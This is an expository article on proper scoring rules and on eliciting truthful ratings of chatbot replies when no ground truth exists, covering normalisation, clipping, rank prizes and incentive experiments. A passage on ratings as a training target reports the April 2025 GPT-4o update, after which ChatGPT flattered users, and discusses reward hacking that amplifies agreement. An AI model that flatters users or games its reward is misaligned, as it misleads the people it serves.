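# Proper scoring rules for eliciting truthful judgements when no single ground truth exists

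## What it means to elicit a judgement without a ground truth

A scoring rule is a function that turns a reported probability and an observed outcome into a number. Meteorologists use scoring rules to grade forecasts, and economists use them to reward people for stating what they believe. The most useful ones are strictly proper, which means that a forecaster expects the highest score only if she reports the probability she holds. All scoring rules require the outcome, so nobody can score a forecast of rain until they know whether it rained.

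Many questions have no answer that can later be checked against an observation. For example, chatbot developers ask people questions such as "is this reply tactful?" Researchers call the task of getting honest answers to such questions information elicitation without verification. Lehmann (2025), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, reviewed more than 25 methods for it and found limited and mostly weak evidence that they make people more truthful.

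### The forecaster and the rater

Suppose a forecaster says on Monday evening that there is a 70% chance of rain on Tuesday. By Tuesday night, a rain gauge shows whether it rained. *Forecast verification*, a reference site maintained by meteorologists, notes that observations contain measurement and sampling errors, and that people mostly ignore these errors, which does little harm as long as they are much smaller than the errors in the forecast. More importantly, the forecast has no effect on what the gauge collects. A ground truth is an outcome that is correct independently of what anyone reports.

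A rater is a person or a model that judges an item, such as a chatbot's reply. The rater's private opinion of the item is the judgement (the technical literature says "signal"), and what the rater tells the scorer is the report. The two can differ because the rater wants to please whoever set the task, or is tired and clicks the first button. Lehmann adds that forming a judgement takes effort, and that a rater who cares only about the reward has no incentive to make that effort if every answer earns the same reward.

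Eliciting a judgement means getting a rater both to form it and to report it. A scorer can compare a forecaster's report with an outcome, such as a gauge reading. There is no such outcome for a rater's judgement, so most of the methods Lehmann reviews compare the rater's report with other people's reports.

### Truthful, calibrated, accurate, informative

Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, distinguished three things that people conflate when they praise a forecast: whether it matches the forecaster's own judgement, whether it matches the weather, and whether it benefits its users. He called the first "consistency", which this literature calls truthfulness. It is hard to observe even when the weather is on record. Brooks and Doswell (1996) used Murphy's scheme to compare forecasts with observations and wrote that they could not say anything about consistency.

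The match between forecasts and the weather also has several parts, three of which matter most for scoring. Four bad forecasters work in an imaginary town where it rains on half of all days.

The first forecaster trusts a barometer, unaware that it is broken and its needle moves at random. Each day he reports a 90% or 10% chance of rain, depending on the reading. His reports are truthful because they match his beliefs, but they don't help predict rain, since it rains on half the days he reports 90% and half the days he reports 10%.

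Every morning, a colleague with a working barometer is either 90% sure it will rain or 90% sure it won't, but he always says 50% to avoid complaints. He is calibrated because it rains on half of the days for which he says 50%. Yet he never reports what he believes, his forecasts are never close to what happens, and his listeners learn nothing they couldn't have learned from the town's climate records.

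A report is accurate if it is close to what happened, so a single report can be accurate by luck. The third forecaster expects a dry Tuesday, but he tosses a coin and announces that rain is certain. It rains, so his report was accurate even though he didn't believe it. Over the year, it rains only half the times he says rain is certain, so these forecasts are neither calibrated nor useful for planning.

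The last forecaster has a good barometer but wants to mislead his listeners. He says 10% when he believes 90%, and 90% when he believes 10%. His reports are untruthful, badly calibrated and far from the outcome, but a listener who knows he does this can reverse them and predict as well as if he were honest. His reports are therefore informative, meaning that they help someone predict the outcome. *Forecast verification* describes a similar property, resolution, which forecasts can have even if they are wrong.

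Without an outcome, accuracy and calibration have no meaning, since both relate a report to an outcome. Truthfulness still applies, because it relates a report only to what the rater thinks. Informativeness applies in part, because a report can still help someone predict other reports, and several of the methods that work without an outcome rely on this.

*How generalizable is good judgment?* describes two "silver standards" that a scorer can check when no gold standard is available: whether a person judges comparable items similarly, and whether they judge dissimilar items differently. These test skill and care, but they do not establish honesty, because the forecaster with the grudge would pass both.

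It is also unclear what a truthful report should match. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 people choose the better of two chatbot replies and then explain their choices. On four trials per person, Wu showed them the reply they had rejected as though they had chosen it, and asked them to explain why. Participants did not report the swap in 91% of these 200 trials, and some praised the reply they had rejected. The two replies were not shown side by side at this stage, so the experiment tested memory for unfamiliar text as well as firmness of preference, and some of the explanations still fitted the original choice. Raters' judgements in comparisons of this kind may be weak and may change with how the question is presented, though the results do not show that raters had no judgement when they chose.

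### Four ways to lack a ground truth

Lehmann classifies the problem by who can observe the fact and when, and in each of his classes a fact exists. A different classification helps for ratings of text, because some questions about text have no such fact, and what a truthful report is about depends on the kind of question.

Sometimes the fact exists but is hidden or hard to check. A long mathematical proof is right or wrong regardless of anyone's opinion, but a specialist might need months to find out which. A truthful report states the rater's belief about the proof, such as "I think it is 80% likely to be right." Lehmann's examples include a police officer who relies on witnesses to a crime, and officials who want to know what a policy they did not adopt would have done. In another of his examples, the fact comes to light too late to reward anyone. An adviser estimates the chance that a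 firm will go bankrupt this quarter, and the firm will pay her afterwards. If it goes bankrupt, she gets nothing whatever she said, so her best report is a zero chance of bankruptcy.

Hidden facts differ from the other situations because a scorer can check a few of them. Lehmann notes that scoring rules keep their properties when verification is merely possible, so a scorer could elicit honest beliefs about whether ten studies will replicate as long as there is some chance that someone will repeat at least one of them. He advises against the substitutes whenever the truth is available. With a real outcome, telling the truth is the best policy whatever other raters do, at least for a person who cares only about the average payment. When the reward depends on other people's reports, the raters are playing a game with one another and can collude.

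The fact may instead be private to the rater. Only the person who received a reply can answer "Did this reply help you?" Lehmann's example is a drug trial in which patients report their side effects and whether they drank alcohol. *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (2016) gives the example of a survey about involvement in crime, where respondents have an obvious temptation to lie. Because a truthful report describes the rater's own experience, two raters can give opposite answers and both be honest and correct. A scorer who marks one of them down for disagreeing has misunderstood the question. Other people's answers provide only statistical evidence about a rater's experience, because people who resemble her probably had similar experiences.

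There may be no fact about tact beyond how people judge it. Even if tact is a real quality about which whole populations might be wrong, the scorer's position is the same, because people's responses are all anyone can observe. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, contrasts questions such as "does this image contain a bird?", on which people largely agree, with "is this comment toxic?", on which careful people continue to differ. She prefers "variation" to "disagreement" because "disagreement" implies that the views cannot all hold, and she distinguishes both from errors such as slips of attention. She cites Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, who found plausible variation in at least 20% of their data.

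When a question has no single ground truth, a rater's truthful report could be about her own response ("I find this tactful") or about a population ("about 60% of adults in this country would find it tactful"). Only the second has an outcome that someone could observe, by asking the population. The rating distribution is the share of a stated population that would give each answer, and a forecast of it can be right or wrong much as a weather forecast can. If the instructions don't specify which report to give, raters will give a mixture of the two.

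The last situation is a defect in the question. Suppose a user complains to a chatbot about her sister, and the reply is gentle with the user and scathing about the sister. The question "Is the reply tactful?" doesn't specify toward whom, so a rater may well find both "yes" and "no" reasonable. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) defines a rating task as underspecified when it offers fewer options than there are sets of options that a rater might endorse. A yes/no question has two options but three such sets: yes alone, no alone, and both. A rater who endorses both cannot answer truthfully on a form with only two buttons. Adding a "maybe" button, with an instruction to press it whenever both answers seem reasonable, fixes the form.

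Without the repair, the recorded answers depend partly on how undecided raters break the tie. Guerdan and colleagues write this as *O* = *F*(*E*θ), where θ is the share of raters whose considered answer is each set of options, *E* the chances that a slip turns one set into another, *F* the chances of picking each option from a given set, and *O* the recorded shares of "yes" and "no". For example, 40% of raters might endorse only "yes", 20% only "no" and 40% both. With no slips, the recorded share of "yes" is 70% if three-quarters of the undecided raters choose "yes" and 50% if only a quarter do, though nobody's view of the reply has changed. The model uses the same *E* and *F* for all raters, which is a simplification, since people from different backgrounds may break ties differently.

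Guerdan and colleagues had five commercial language models rate comments for toxicity. The model that looked best by the usual comparison with human ratings performed 34% worse than the one they chose after allowing for questions with more than one right answer.

A rough way to tell an underspecified question from one with no factual answer is to reword the question and ask again. If the answers converge once all the raters know that "tactful" means tactful towards the user, the original question was unclear. Any remaining disagreement comes from differences between the raters or from their mistakes. Many real rating tasks involve both unclear wording and these other sources of disagreement.

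### An invented example: ten raters and one reply

Later sections return to the following invented case. A user tells a chatbot that she failed to get a job. The chatbot replies with a sentence of sympathy and then lists three faults in her application. Ten raters each answer the question "Is this reply tactful?" Six belong to group A and four to group B, which might be two countries with different customs about frank advice.

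| | Yes | No | Share saying yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A (6 raters) | 5 | 1 | 83% |
| Group B (4 raters) | 1 | 3 | 25% |
| All ten | 6 | 4 | 60% |

Even if all ten raters paid attention and reported what they thought, a scorer who takes the majority answer, "yes", as the outcome will count the three members of group B who said "no" as wrong. The majority also depends on who sat on the panel. With four raters from A and six from B, and the same approval rates within each group, about 48% would say yes and the majority answer would be "no". The overall approval rate of 60% also doesn't describe either group. A member of group B could truthfully answer "no" for herself and also truthfully predict that 60% of the panel will say yes.

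Real ratings seem to divide in similar ways. Gu (2025) reports in *Introducing SEAL Showdown* that ChatGPT led among users aged 30 to 50 on a leaderboard run by the company Scale, while Gemini was level with ChatGPT and Claude among users over 50. These figures are Scale's own and come from its product announcement.

### Ratings as a target

Developers now use ratings of this sort to train and evaluate language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people choose the better of two replies. Developers fit a "reward model" to predict those choices, then train the chatbot to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. According to *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026), the dominant methods for training models to behave well and for evaluating them use feedback from people or from other models already trained on human feedback.

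Public rankings have the same basis. On the site Arena, visitors compare two anonymous replies and vote for one. Mehr News' *رتبه بندی مدلهای هوش مصنوعی* (2026) reported that by August 2026 Arena's text ranking drew on more than 7.9 million votes about 394 models. ITHome's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), which covers the ranking for the third week of November, cautions that it reflects users' subjective preferences rather than absolute ability. Arena added a separate measure of factual correctness in 2026.

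When ratings are used as a reward, training favours whatever raises them, including behaviour that raters did not mean to encourage. A well-known case is the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, after which ChatGPT flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and that this and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may together have caused the sycophancy. The company said the changes "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had been restraining the flattery (quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*). OpenAI withdrew the update.

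*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) gives the usual general explanation that raters may prefer replies that affirm their views, and that training on their preferences then amplifies the agreement. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) treats this as part of a wider problem, which is that feedback of any kind only partly specifies the desired behaviour.

Researchers disagree about how much of the flattery comes from ratings. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy at successive stages of training in three openly documented models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, on three benchmarks. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points in those four. The models had already been trained on example replies, and at that point they showed at least 92% of the sycophancy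 they had after preference training. Ratings therefore look like a secondary source of sycophancy in models of this size. The GPT-4o update differed in that it added clicks from ordinary users to an existing reward.

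## Strictly proper scoring rules and what normalising does to them

Take again the forecaster who believes on Monday that there is a 70% chance of rain on Tuesday. A scorer will pay her once someone has read the rain gauge, and she may report any probability she likes. Call her belief *q*, her report *r* and the outcome *y*, which is 1 if it rains and 0 if it stays dry. The scoring rule *S*(*r*, *y*) gives her reward. On Monday she can't know which reward she will get, but she can work out what each report would earn on average if her belief is right:

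expected score = *q* × *S*(*r*, 1) + (1 − *q*) × *S*(*r*, 0)

A rule is proper if, whatever her belief, no report has a higher expected score than the honest one, *r* = *q*. It is strictly proper if every other report has a lower expected score. A flat fee of $10 is proper but not strictly proper, because she gets the same amount whatever she reports. A payment of $1 whenever the outcome she called more likely happens is also proper but not strictly proper. If her belief is 0.7, for example, she does equally well with any report above 0.5. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) traces the word "proper" to a 1968 paper by Winkler and Murphy, and the idea to 1952 at the latest.

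### A belief of 0.7 under two rewards

Suppose the reward is 1 − (*r* − *y*)², so that she loses the square of the distance between her report and the outcome. If she reports 0.7, she gets 0.91 if it rains and 0.51 if it doesn't, which averages 0.79 given her belief. If she reports 0.5 she gets 0.75 either way. If she reports 1 she gets 1 if it rains and nothing if it doesn't, an average of 0.70. The honest report is the best of these, and a little algebra shows that it is the best of all, because the expected score equals

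1 − *q*(1 − *q*) − (*r* − *q*)²

Her report appears only in the last term, which is zero when *r* = *q* and reduces her score otherwise.

Suppose the scorer drops the square, so that the reward is 1 − |*r* − *y*|. This linear reward equals the probability she gave to whatever happened. Reporting her true belief of 0.7 now earns 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 on average, while reporting 1 earns 0.70. Her average rises as her report approaches 1, so she should claim to be certain of rain. A forecaster who is only 51% sure should do the same, so the scorer cannot tell the two apart.

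Faults like this are easy to miss. Gneiting and Raftery discuss a criterion for choosing between statistical models that penalises a numerical forecast for both the squared distance between its mean and the outcome and the variance the forecaster states. A forecaster therefore does best by reporting her true mean with a variance of zero, however uncertain she is.

### The quadratic, logarithmic and spherical rules

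Glenn Brier proposed the quadratic rule in 1950. For a question with several possible outcomes, the forecaster gives each a probability, and her loss is the sum of the squared differences between those probabilities and what happened (1 for the outcome that occurred, 0 for the others). With two outcomes the sum is 2(*r* − *y*)², twice the loss in the example above. Many writers call this loss the "Brier score", so a lower score is better. The average loss splits into parts that measure calibration and informativeness separately.

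The logarithmic rule goes back at least to I. J. Good in 1952. The reward is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred, so it is zero if she gave that outcome probability 1 and negative otherwise. When there are three or more outcomes, the logarithmic rule and its rescaled versions are the only strictly proper rules in which the reward depends on that probability alone. Under the quadratic rule, the reward also depends on how she spread the rest of her probability over the other outcomes. Statisticians also use the logarithmic rule when there is no forecaster. In the standard method of maximum likelihood, they choose the model with the highest average logarithmic score on a set of data.

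The spherical rule corrects the linear reward by dividing the probability given to the outcome that occurred by the square root of the sum of the squares of all the reported probabilities. If we draw the report as an arrow with one coordinate for each outcome, the division scales the arrow to length 1, so its tip lies on a sphere. Exaggerating makes the original arrow longer, which increases the divisor and removes the gain from exaggerating. In 1971, Good described a wider family of rules that includes this one.

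The table gives the average reward for a forecaster who believes 0.7, using natural logarithms.

| Report | Quadratic | Logarithmic | Spherical | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.69 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.79 | −0.61 | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| 0.9 | 0.75 | −0.76 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| 1 | 0.70 | −∞ | 0.70 | 0.70 |

None of these rules gives credit for a near miss. Suppose someone predicts how many stars, from one to five, a reader will give a chatbot's reply, and the reader gives five. A forecaster who was certain of four stars has the same Brier loss as one who was certain of one star. To give credit for near misses, the scorer can split the question into yes/no questions ("at most one star?", "at most two?" and so on up to four) and add up the quadratic losses. The forecaster who said four stars is then wrong on one question, and the one who said one star is wrong on all four. The sum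 is still strictly proper for the whole distribution. Meteorologists use a version for continuous quantities such as temperature, called the continuous ranked probability score.

### Where proper rules come from

There are infinitely many strictly proper rules, and all of them have the same geometry. A graph of the forecaster's expected reward against her belief *q* that it will rain shows it. Under the quadratic reward, a report of 0.7 earns 0.51 if it is dry and 0.91 if it rains, so its expected reward rises in a straight line from 0.51 at *q* = 0 to 0.91 at *q* = 1. A report of 0.5 gives a flat line at 0.75, and a report of 1 gives a line from 0 to 1.

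Every possible report has such a line. A forecaster with belief *q* wants the line that is highest at *q*, so her best expected reward lies on the upper edge of all the lines. The upper edge of a set of straight lines is always convex, meaning that it never bends downwards. For the quadratic reward it is the curve *G*(*q*) = 1 − *q*(1 − *q*), which sags from 1 at the ends to 0.75 in the middle. The reward is strictly proper because each report's line touches the curve only where the belief equals the report and lies below it everywhere else.

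It also works backwards. Start with any curve *G* that bends upwards throughout, with no straight stretches. To find the rewards for a report *r*, draw the tangent to the curve at *r* and read its height at the two ends:

*S*(*r*, 1) = *G*(*r*) + (1 − *r*)*G*′(*r*)

*S*(*r*, 0) = *G*(*r*) − *r* *G*′(*r*)

Here *G*′(*r*) is the slope of the curve at *r*. The resulting rule is strictly proper, and apart from technicalities about infinite scores, every strictly proper rule arises this way. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), McCarthy gave the general result for finitely many outcomes in 1956. Savage used it in 1971 in a theory of what subjective probabilities are, and Gneiting and Raftery completed it for general outcomes in their 2007 paper.

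The linear reward fails the test because its upper edge is a V made of two straight segments, one from the report 0 and one from the report 1. The lines for all other reports touch the edge only at the point of the V, where the forecaster believes 0.5 and all reports have the same expected reward.

The picture also shows what a dishonest report costs. It is the vertical gap, at the forecaster's true belief, between the curve and the tangent she chose. Mathematicians call such a gap a divergence: it is zero when report and belief coincide and positive otherwise, but unlike an ordinary distance it may change if the two swap places. For the quadratic reward the gap is (*r* − *q*)². For the logarithmic rule it is

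*q* ln(*q*/*r*) + (1 − *q*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *r*))

which is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of information theory. Savage showed that, for yes/no questions, only multiples of the squared difference are symmetric. If a scorer wants the cost of saying 0.6 when you believe 0.7 to match the cost of saying 0.7 when you believe 0.6, and likewise for every other pair, the quadratic rule is the only choice.

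The rules therefore differ in which errors they penalise heavily. Someone who believes 0.6 and reports 0.5 loses 0.01 under the quadratic reward and 0.02 under the logarithmic one. Someone who believes 0.99 and reports 0.89 also loses 0.01 under the quadratic reward, but about 0.08 under the logarithmic one.

A 1989 result by Schervish, restated by Gneiting and Raftery, explains the difference in terms of decisions. For example, people might take an umbrella when the forecast chance of rain exceeds a personal threshold, which could be 5% for someone who hates getting wet and 90% for someone who hates carrying it. A proper score adds up the losses the forecast causes across a crowd of such people. The quadratic rule corresponds to thresholds spread evenly from 0 to 1, while the logarithmic rule gives far more weight to people whose thresholds are near 0 or 1. A scorer who knows what decisions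 the reports will inform can choose the rule accordingly.

### The rule decides which question the rater answers

So far the forecaster has reported a probability for every outcome, but a scorer often wants only a single number, such as the average star rating a reply would get. The reward then determines which number an honest and self-interested rater gives.

Suppose a rater believes that a randomly chosen reader has a 40% chance of giving a reply one star, a 30% chance of four and a 30% chance of five. The scorer asks for "your best guess" and will compare it with one such reader's rating. If the penalty is the square of the error, the rater should say 3.1, the mean. If the penalty is the size of the error, she should say 4, the median. If she gets a prize only for an exact match, she should say 1, the most common rating. All three answers are truthful, but averaging answers from raters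 scored in these different ways would mix estimates of the mean, the median and the most common rating.

A reward elicits a summary of someone's beliefs if reporting the correct value of that summary gives the highest expected reward, whatever those beliefs are. Lambert, Pennock and Shoham (2008) studied this notion in general in *Eliciting properties of probability distributions*. *An Axiomatic Study of Scoring Rule Markets* builds on their work and uses the median as its example of a summary that a trader in a prediction market could be paid to reveal. The linear reward for the rain forecast also elicits the median of *y*, but the scorer wanted the chance of rain. If that chance is 70%, the median is 1.

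Some summaries cannot be elicited by any reward. *Multi-Observation Elicitation* (2017) gives the variance as the well-known case. If a rater is sure that a reply will get one star, or sure that it will get five, the variance is zero, so "0" must be her best report. If she instead thinks one and five stars are equally likely, the expected reward of any report is the average of its rewards in those two cases. "0" was the best report in both, so it is still the best. But the variance is now 4, so no reward can make the true variance the best report in all three cases.

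This matters for ratings because a developer may well want to know how divided people are about a reply. The scorer can get around the obstacle by asking the rater for the whole distribution under a strictly proper rule, then calculating the variance from it. It is also enough to ask for the expected rating and the expected square of the rating, because the variance is the second number minus the square of the first.

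### Normalising by constants

Scores often come in inconvenient units, so people rescale them. Whether this does any harm depends on what they rescale by.

Adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying every reward by the same positive number, does not change which report is best. For example, the reward 1 − 4(*r* − *y*)² gives 0 for a report of 0.5 and a maximum of 1 for a perfect report. A forecaster who believes 0.7 expects 0.16 if she reports honestly, 0 if she says 0.5 and −0.20 if she says 1, which is the same order as before rescaling. Rewards can still fall below 0, since a report of 0 or 1 that turns out to be wrong earns −3.

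*The geometry of proper scoring rules* gives a slightly broader condition, under which the scorer may also add any quantity that depends only on the outcome, such as a bonus of 5 whenever it rains. The forecaster can't affect the rain, so the bonus doesn't change what she should report. The expected score she loses by misreporting is multiplied by the same constant as the reward and is otherwise unchanged.

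### Dividing by a baseline

A common wish is to express a score relative to some simple forecast that anyone could have made. Suppose that it rains on 20% of days in the forecaster's town, so the baseline is always 0.2. On this particular evening she has good reason to think the chance is 0.5. The scorer decides to divide her loss by the loss of the baseline on the same day:

1 − (*r* − *y*)² / (0.2 − *y*)²

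This normalisation gives a perfect report a score of 1 and a report that copies the baseline a score of 0, but the divisor depends on the weather. The baseline's loss is 0.64 if it rains and only 0.04 if it stays dry, so a given error lowers the score sixteen times as much on a dry day as on a wet one.

The forecaster should therefore report as if dry weather were sixteen times as likely, relative to rain, as she really thinks. She believes the odds of rain are 1 to 1, so she should report odds of 1 to 16, a probability of 1/17, or about 0.06. With that report she expects to earn 0.26. If she honestly reports 0.5, she expects −2.32, far worse than copying the baseline. The reward gives her an incentive to report that rain is unusually unlikely when she believes it is unusually likely.

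The general formula is useful for checking other schemes. If the scorer multiplies the quadratic loss by *w*₁ when the event happens and by *w*₀ when it doesn't, the best report is

*r* = *q* *w*₁ / (*q* *w*₁ + (1 − *q*)*w*₀)

This equals *q* for every belief only if the two weights are the same. A baseline of 0.5 has the same loss in both cases, so dividing by that loss gives the harmless reward 1 − 4(*r* − *y*)² again. The adviser who will not be paid if her client goes bankrupt has a weight of zero on bankruptcy, so her best report under the formula is zero.

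The scorer can keep a baseline without this distortion in two easy ways. The first is to subtract the forecaster's loss from the baseline's loss instead of dividing by the baseline's loss, so that her score is (0.2 − *y*)² − (*r* − *y*)². The first term depends only on the outcome, so honest reporting still maximises her expected score, and a positive score still means that she beat the baseline. The second is to divide by a number fixed beforehand, such as the baseline's average loss over the previous year.

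### Skill scores

Meteorologists normally apply a baseline to a whole series of forecasts. A skill score takes the forecaster's average score, subtracts the average score of a reference forecast, and divides by the difference between a perfect average and the reference average:

skill = (forecaster − reference) / (perfect − reference)

The reference is usually the local climate record. A skill of 1 means perfect forecasts, 0 means no better than the climate record, and a negative value means worse. Normalising is meant to compare forecasters fairly across places, since raw scores can make a mediocre forecaster in a desert, where the weather is more predictable, look better than an excellent one on a stormy coast.

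Skill scores are nevertheless generally improper, even when the underlying rule is strictly proper, because the reference forecast's score depends on the weather that occurred. For a single forecast scored with the quadratic rule, the skill score is the ratio in the example above. Murphy showed in 1973 that the gain from dishonesty shrinks as the number of independent forecasts grows, because one day's weather then hardly changes the total in the denominator. Gneiting and Raftery accept that result but reject a 2004 claim that the Brier skill score is proper without qualification.

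The distortion from normalising shrinks as the number of forecasts grows. Suppose the forecaster believes 0.5 on every day and the reference forecast is always 0.2. Her best report is 0.06 with one day, about 0.45 with ten, and within half a percentage point of 0.5 with a hundred. A national weather service can therefore ignore the problem, but someone who normalises a rater's scores after ten questions probably shouldn't ignore it, especially if the reference is close to 0 or 1, where its two possible losses differ most.

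### Clipping the logarithmic score

The logarithmic score has no lower limit. A forecaster who gives a probability of zero to something that then happens scores minus infinity, and her average stays at minus infinity however many good forecasts she makes. Decision Science News, a blog, relays a story that the decision scientist Ron Howard marked a multiple-choice exam at Stanford this way. Students assigned probabilities to the alternatives A to D, and their mark for each question was the logarithm of the probability they had assigned to the correct one.

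Scorers who want to keep the rule but avoid infinite scores usually impose a limit, and it matters where they impose it. One way is to limit the report, so that any probability below 0.01 counts as 0.01 and any above 0.99 counts as 0.99. A forecaster who is 99.9% sure then does equally well with any report from 0.99 upwards. The rule remains proper because an honest report is still among her best options, but it is no longer strictly proper because a report of 0.99 scores just as well.

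The other way is to limit the penalty, so that a forecaster can never score below ln 0.01, about −4.6, but can still score 0 for a perfect report. The resulting rule is not proper. A forecaster who is 98% sure expects −0.098 if she says so, but if she claims to be certain, she expects 2% of −4.6, or −0.092, which is better. Very confident forecasters are the ones who gain from exaggerating, because the limit reduces the penalty only for the worst mistakes.

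For continuous quantities, the logarithmic score can also reward forecasters for knowing how the data were rounded. The forecaster reports a probability density, which can be arbitrarily high over a narrow enough range. If she knows that the recorded values are always whole numbers, she can put a thin spike on each of them and get an enormous score. Gneiting and Raftery report that a 2005 competition on predictive uncertainty had this kind of problem. The scorer can remove the incentive by allowing forecasts only of the values that can occur, or by using a rule based on cumulative probabilities instead of densities, such as the continuous ranked probability score.

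### Prizes for rank

Contests and leaderboards convert scores into ranks, and a prize for the highest rank can undo strict properness. Suppose ten forecasters all believe that the chance of rain is 70%, and the one with the best quadratic score wins $100. If all of them report 0.7 and the organiser draws lots, each has a 10% chance of the prize. If one reports 0.71 instead, she will have the best score if it rains, so her chance rises to 70%.

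The others can reason in the same way, which drives the reports up towards 1. But if the other nine all report 1, the tenth does better by reporting 0.99. She then wins alone if it stays dry, which raises her chance of winning from 10% to 30%. Her best report depends on what she expects her rivals to report, and it need not match her belief.

The contest distorts forecasts because a tiny lead earns as much as a large one, not because forecasters compete. A scorer can pay people relative to one another and still preserve the incentive to report truthfully. For example, each forecaster might receive her own score minus the average score of the others. She can't change the others' scores, so subtracting their average doesn't affect her incentive, and the payments sum to zero across the group. Lambert, Langford and colleagues developed a similar scheme, weighted-score wagering, in *Self-Financed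 Wagering Mechanisms for Forecasting*. It lets people stake different amounts of money and requires no funds from the organiser.

### Risk and payment in lottery tickets

All of this assumes that people want the highest average reward. Many would accept a lower average for more certainty. Under the quadratic reward, with payments in dollars, a forecaster who believes an event has probability 0.7 and reports 0.7 gets 91 cents if it happens and 51 cents if it doesn't. If she reports 0.5, she gets 75 cents either way. Someone whose satisfaction grows with the square root of the payment would do best by reporting about 0.65. Stronger dislike of risk would move her report closer to 0.5.

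Economists had long noticed that people's reports in experiments lean towards the middle, and they usually attributed this to risk aversion. The standard remedy is to pay participants in chances of winning a prize instead of money. Hossain and Okui published the version now in common use, the binarized scoring rule, in 2013. The prize is fixed, say at $8, and the quadratic score determines the probability of winning it. A report of 0.8 gives a 96% chance of the prize if the event happens and a 36% chance if it doesn't. Since the participant wins either $8 or nothing, in theory anyone who prefers $8 should want the highest overall chance of winning it, whatever their attitude to risk.

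### Whether explaining the incentives helps

Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested that theory on students in Pittsburgh. Experimenters don't usually know what a participant believes, so the researchers told participants the answer. A computer chose a red or a blue urn, and participants learned the chance that it had chosen the red one, for instance 3 in 10. Their first task was to state the probability that the urn was red. In that case, an honest and attentive participant would say 30%, and any other answer counted as a false report.

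Everyone heard that honest reporting gave the best chance of winning the $8. The groups, of about 60 people each, received different amounts of additional information. One group saw on screen the exact chances of winning under a red and a blue urn for each report they were considering, while another saw no such figures.

Participants who saw the incentive figures made false reports 41.5% of the time, compared with 21.7% for those who did not. If the incentives encouraged honesty, seeing them should have made people more honest. The difference came from cases in which the right answer was 20, 30, 70 or 80%, where the rates were 52.8% and 20.3%. When the right answer was 50%, the two groups did about equally well. Among participants who saw the figures, false reports tended to fall between the right answer and 50%. In that group, 15% reported correctly in all ten rounds, compared with half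 of those who did not see the figures.

The penalty for misreporting, (*r* − *q*)², helps to explain this because it is tiny near the truth. With a true chance of 80%, a report of 0.8 gives an 84% overall chance of the prize and a report of 0.7 gives 83%. But the lower report raises the participant's chance of winning from 36% to 51% if it is the less likely urn. Several participants said afterwards that they were attracted to reporting 50%, which guarantees a 75% chance whichever urn it is. Their measured attitudes to risk did not predict who misreported, so the old explanation based on those attitudes doesn't seem to fit.

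Some participants may just have failed to combine the two chances into one. When another group had a calculator to do this, false reports fell to 32.5% overall, still well above the rate in the group without figures. In a separate test, 162 people chose directly among the pairs of chances, with no mention of beliefs or reports. Most did not pick the pair with the highest overall chance of winning. This suggests that many people either don't want the highest chance of winning, as the theory assumes they do, or can't identify which pair gives it.

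The plain quadratic rule, paid in money, showed the same pattern. When the right answer was not 50%, people who saw the incentives gave false reports 39.2% of the time, compared with 25.6% for people who didn't. A later review, *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2024), concludes that the most popular methods of eliciting beliefs discourage truthful reports.

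Repeating a probability you have just been told is an unusual task, so the result may not carry over to beliefs that take work to form. The students also had to revise their estimates after seeing balls drawn from the urn, and there the effect was in the same direction but smaller. With the figures on display, 33% of reports were more than 15 percentage points from the correct value, compared with between 25% and 28% in most of the other groups. Danz and colleagues also repeated a well-known experiment on gender and competition, in which men had been more confident than women of winning a tournament. Without the figures, men put their chance of coming first 15 percentage points higher than women with similar results did. With the figures, the gap was 4 points and no longer statistically significant, so a researcher using the fully explained rule would have concluded that men and women were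 about equally confident.

The mathematics still holds, because it concerns people who maximise an expected score. A computer program trained to maximise its average score fits that description better than a student does. For human raters, the experiments suggest saying truthfully that honesty gives the best chance of a reward, and describing how the payment works without a table of every trade-off. A group that received such a description gave 24.5% false reports, close to the rate in the group that saw no figures. Hiding the numbers is still an awkward solution, because if people are honest only when they don't look closely at the incentives, something other than the incentives is making them honest.

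Danz and colleagues therefore suggest asking for less information. A scorer could ask which outcome a person thinks most likely and pay a fixed sum if she is right, or ask only whether her probability is above some cutoff that matters for the decision. A wrong answer then costs her more, and she can't hedge with a report in the middle. But her answer is also less precise. If a rater says that most people would find a reply tactful, and is paid if a randomly chosen person does, the scorer can't tell whether she expects 55% of people to agree or 95%.

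## What a scoring rule assumes about the outcome

In the urn experiments of Danz and colleagues, nothing a participant said could change the colour of the urn. The proof that honesty earns the highest expected score assumes an outcome of this kind. The proof relies on five premises, and a question such as "Is this reply tactful?" can violate all of them.

### Five premises

A scoring rule assumes that the outcome exists. In the formula for the expected score, the outcome *y* is either 1 or 0. If there is no fact about tact beyond how people judge it, *y* may not stand for anything.

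The scorer must also observe the outcome. Renooij points out in *Forecast Verification and the Uncertain Truth* that the Brier score and other existing scores assume that people can observe it with certainty. This assumption fails for hidden facts. For example, the chatbot listed three faults in the user's job application, and perhaps only the employer knows whether those faults are why she didn't get the job. The assumption also fails for private facts, such as whether the reply helped her.

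A scoring rule assumes that the outcome is the same for every rater. Forecasters can all be scored against the same rain gauge reading, but "Did this reply help you?" has a separate answer for each user. Questions about private facts, like this one, also violate this assumption, as do questions about whether a reply is tactful, if the answer depends on each person's standards.

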